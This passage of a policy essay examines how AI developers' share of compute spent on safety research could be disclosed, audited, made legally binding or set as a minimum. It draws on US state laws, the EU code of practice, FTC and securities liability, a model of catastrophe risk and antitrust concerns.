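New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office within the state's financial regulator, and the office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. That power looks broad enough to cover a breakdown of compute, so New York could perhaps obtain safety shares without a new law, although a developer might challenge such a requirement in court.

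Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

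The same version bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. It does not clearly rule out an auditor that sells the developer other services. A consulting firm that runs a joint business with a developer might qualify as its auditor, depending on how the courts read "financial interest".

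All three laws require a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer could make a safety share legally binding by writing it into the framework. Illinois auditors will not normally check how a company divides its chips, but they would have to check OpenAI's 20 percent pledge if the company had put it in its framework. OpenAI could still drop the pledge, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore let developers make a credible commitment, though they also give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

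In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by another method, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Measure 8.2 of that chapter comes closer than any of the other rules to covering safety spending. It commits a company's management to overseeing the resources of the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources, which include staff, money, information and computing power, must be appropriate to the risk.

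The measure sets no minimum and does not require companies to publish amounts. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, so it could ask a signatory for the figures behind a claim that its resources are appropriate. It would need comparable figures from other developers to judge that claim.

### Liability for false safety claims

The three state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A false safety share would arguably break this rule. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Fines of that size would not deter a company that expects to gain $50 million from a false figure, even if it were certain to be caught.

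Illinois also protects some of the people who could expose a false figure. Staff who manage the risk of serious incidents are protected when they report violations, including false statements about risk management, to state or federal authorities. These protections do not cover telling a journalist. They may also exclude the engineer who schedules computing jobs and would notice a false figure first, although the state's general whistleblower law might help. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

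Consumer-protection law applies more widely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed at the end of September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It did not say whether it had found any violations. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators can use these materials to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

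Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. Suppose a developer advertises that 20 percent of its research compute goes to safety, while its own logs record 2 percent. The FTC could use the logs to prove the claim false, but it would still have to show that the figure mattered to customers. That would be fairly easy if hospitals had asked for the figure before signing contracts.

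Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, an investor has to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misstated something important, and that the investor lost money as a result. The rule also covers shares in private companies. When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over an important error in the documents it files for the sale, without proving that it meant to deceive them. A false safety share in a prospectus could cost the company money if investors cared about it and the share price fell when the truth came out.

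Saying nothing carries much less legal risk than making a false claim. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can sue over an omission under the anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. Penalties for false claims therefore work better alongside a duty to disclose.

### How regulators could use a safety share

If safety shares were comparable across developers, a regulator could use them to decide whom to inspect. Inspecting developers with high shares less often seems unwise, because a developer with a high share may also have the most dangerous models. A sudden change in a developer's share would be more informative. If it fell from 8 to 3 percent just as the developer began training a new model, the regulator would have a good reason to visit.

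Governments could also ask for the figures when they buy AI systems. A health ministry could require every bidder to supply an audited breakdown of its compute, which a single hospital could hardly demand. It would be better not to award extra points for a higher safety share, at least at first, because that would encourage developers to relabel other work as safety.

A third option is for developers to report confidentially to the government, which would publish only industry totals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that governments develop such systems and suggest the distribution of compute as a promising metric to report. Their paper is mainly about how far AI is taking over AI research. They worry that this automation may speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. To find out,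 they want companies to test AI on each kind of research and survey staff about how much faster it makes them.

Industry totals protect commercial secrets but can be misleading. Suppose developer A uses 10 of its 100 units of research compute for safety, and developer B uses 2 of its 100. The industry's share is 6 percent. If B then triples its research compute and both keep the same shares, safety gets 16 of 400 units, or 4 percent. The public would see a decline although neither developer had changed its priorities. With only two developers, each could also subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. The regulator would see the separate figures and could explain such a change, but customers still would not know which developer devotes a larger share to safety.

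New York law already provides for part of this. Developers will send the new office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models, and these summaries are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, the office will publish anonymised totals of serious incidents each year. It could also collect compute figures confidentially and publish anonymised totals.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would rely more on voluntary disclosure. In its August 2026 recommendations, which Noahpinion published, it urges developers to share how far they have automated their research and what is driving AI progress. It argues that the public interest in what individual companies are doing outweighs their commercial concerns. But it opposes requiring companies by law to publish this information. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management, incidents,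 whistleblower protections and the rules models are trained to follow.

A safety share could fall on either side of that line, since it describes both how a company does research and how it manages risk. The case for compulsory disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has produced so little. The Institute hopes that employees and industry bodies will press companies to disclose more, but the most secretive companies are probably the least likely to give in.

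### Floors on safety and caps on capability research

Some researchers want to require a minimum safety share, not just disclosure. Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is more than five times the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for its sample week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a budget also pays for salaries and "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy that Anthropic may not have counted.

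The AI Futures Project's August 2026 plan would set two minimums, one for transparent safety research and one for serving customers. The customer minimum would stop a developer from meeting its safety quota entirely by cutting back on serving customers. The plan would also restrict which models a company may use for research and set a monthly limit on risk.

A cap on capability research slows a developer down without requiring it to do more safety work. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent of all compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean very rapid progress once AI systems improve their own successors. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

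In their illustration of a milder cut, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of all compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research without capability benefits, which includes safety, rises only from 4 to 11 percent. But its share of research compute jumps from about 6 to 37 percent, enough to satisfy a one-third rule if all of it were safety work. A regulator who wants more safety research should therefore set the floor as an amount of computing power or a share of all compute.

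### What a higher share might achieve

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much a higher safety share might reduce the danger and who should give up the chips. In the model, a developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. The model begins when AI can do the work of programmers at an AI company. At full speed, the developer then takes 18 months to build AI that far surpasses top human experts. Its total compute doubles every six months.

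The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of it builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each advance in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. The speed at which this knowledge grows, relative to the starting speed, is:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

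The first half stands for what a developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by watching its models in use. The square root means each extra chip adds less than the one before. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all compute speeds up learning by about 21 percent. If the developer put a third of its research compute into safety, the safety share would be about 18 percent of all compute, and learning would be 46 percent faster than at 5 percent.

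Gan then looks for the policy that reduces the danger most without making customers lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months. The policies below take all the extra safety compute from the compute that would have served customers.

| Policy | Safety's share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
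| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety research does more good because it reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also give up less for it, since the developer has fewer chips at the start and its models are less useful. A constant share reduces danger only about 70 percent as much as the best schedule does. If this is right, a law should set a high minimum now and lower it later, though legislators may find it easier to agree on a low minimum that rises.

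When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the best schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The drop looks much smaller but is really the same result. The model adds up the danger over the whole period and converts the total into a probability:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

The policy cuts the total roughly in half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

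This halving depends on how effective Gan assumes safety research to be. In its worked example, the AI Futures Project judged that a careful safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chose the productivity of safety research to match that reduction. With that productivity, safety research at the starting share halves the danger from a model of given capability about every eight months. No experiment has shown whether safety research works nearly that well.

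The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. In one variant where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe exceeds 99 percent even with a constant increase in safety research. In the model, rivals do not react to the developer's choices, and the regulator can see exactly what every chip is used for. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of real probabilities. They are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting their effects.

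### Who should give up the chips

Taking the extra compute for safety research from capability research instead of customers would give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay when the developer finishes its capability research and can use those chips for something else. If customers could use all those chips at once, they would lose a lot from the delay, and Gan finds that the extra compute should come entirely from customers. If the chips suited only training, customers would lose less, so some of the compute should come from capability research too. In the baseline, the switch between these two results happens when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

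Whether the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research also depends on how much of that research the developer already does. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of all compute, moving a percentage point away from it causes little delay, and the compute should come from there in either case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

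In the baseline, whether the chips for safety come from capability research or from serving customers hardly affects the danger. The choice matters more for a developer that devotes 65 percent of its compute to capability research and could not readily switch those chips to customers. For that developer, the best policy that also cuts research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a further 8.5 percentage points. A minimum safety share that lets the developer choose where to find the chips could miss that benefit, because a company in a race will probably protect its capability research.

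### Objections to a minimum

The most obvious objection to a minimum safety share is that developers would relabel capability research as safety work. Whether relabeling is enough to comply depends on how high the minimum is. Suppose a developer can raise its reported safety share of research compute from 6 to 16 percent by counting all its mixed work as safety. That would meet a 10 percent minimum but is only about half of a one-third minimum. To reach a third, the developer would have to do much more safety work or lie about its main capability projects, and an auditor could detect that lie more easily than the relabeling of mixed work.

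Developers may not yet have the records that a minimum safety share would require. Gan points out that Anthropic based its 6 percent figure on best-effort labels and plans its compute as a whole rather than by individual job. A government could address this by requiring audited disclosures for a year or two before setting any minimum. The government would also learn what shares are normal, which nobody outside the companies knows now.

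A high floor is harder to evade but more likely to cause waste. A developer that has to increase its safety compute fivefold within months won't have enough researchers or good ideas to use it well, and may just repeat the same tests. Even wasted chips slow capability research if they are taken from it, which gives people more time to make AI safer. But delay also prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. In Gan's model, slowing capability research on its own increases the danger if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed. It would be better to raise the floor gradually and let developers meet part of it by giving chip time to outside safety researchers, who are usually short of it.

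A minimum might also favour the largest companies, because the cost of logging every job and paying an auditor does not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The smaller company may also need most of its chips to keep up with competitors. The Institute for Progress warns against rules that concentrate power in a few companies or put cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage. The state laws partly avoid concentrating power by exempting companies with lower revenue from their main duties, and a minimum share could do the same or rise with a company's total compute. The disadvantage to cautious countries is harder to avoid. A government can apply its minimum to foreign developers that sell models in its market, but it would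 struggle to check the records of a developer whose chips are all in China.

Companies could agree on a minimum safety share among themselves, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output. Courts condemn the clearest agreements to restrict output whatever their purpose, so a concern for safety would probably not be a defence in those cases. In less clear cases, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each decided its own development schedule.

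An agreed safety share falls between the two. It commits companies to useful research but takes chips away from their products, and a rival or customer might sue. Existing law only partly protects joint research, according to Holland & Knight. Dario Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust exemption.

The antitrust objection is much weaker when a government sets the minimum, because companies that obey the same law have not agreed to restrict anything. Each company could also report its compute to a regulator without revealing it to rivals. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer a legal minimum to a private agreement, but it does not help decide how high the minimum should be.
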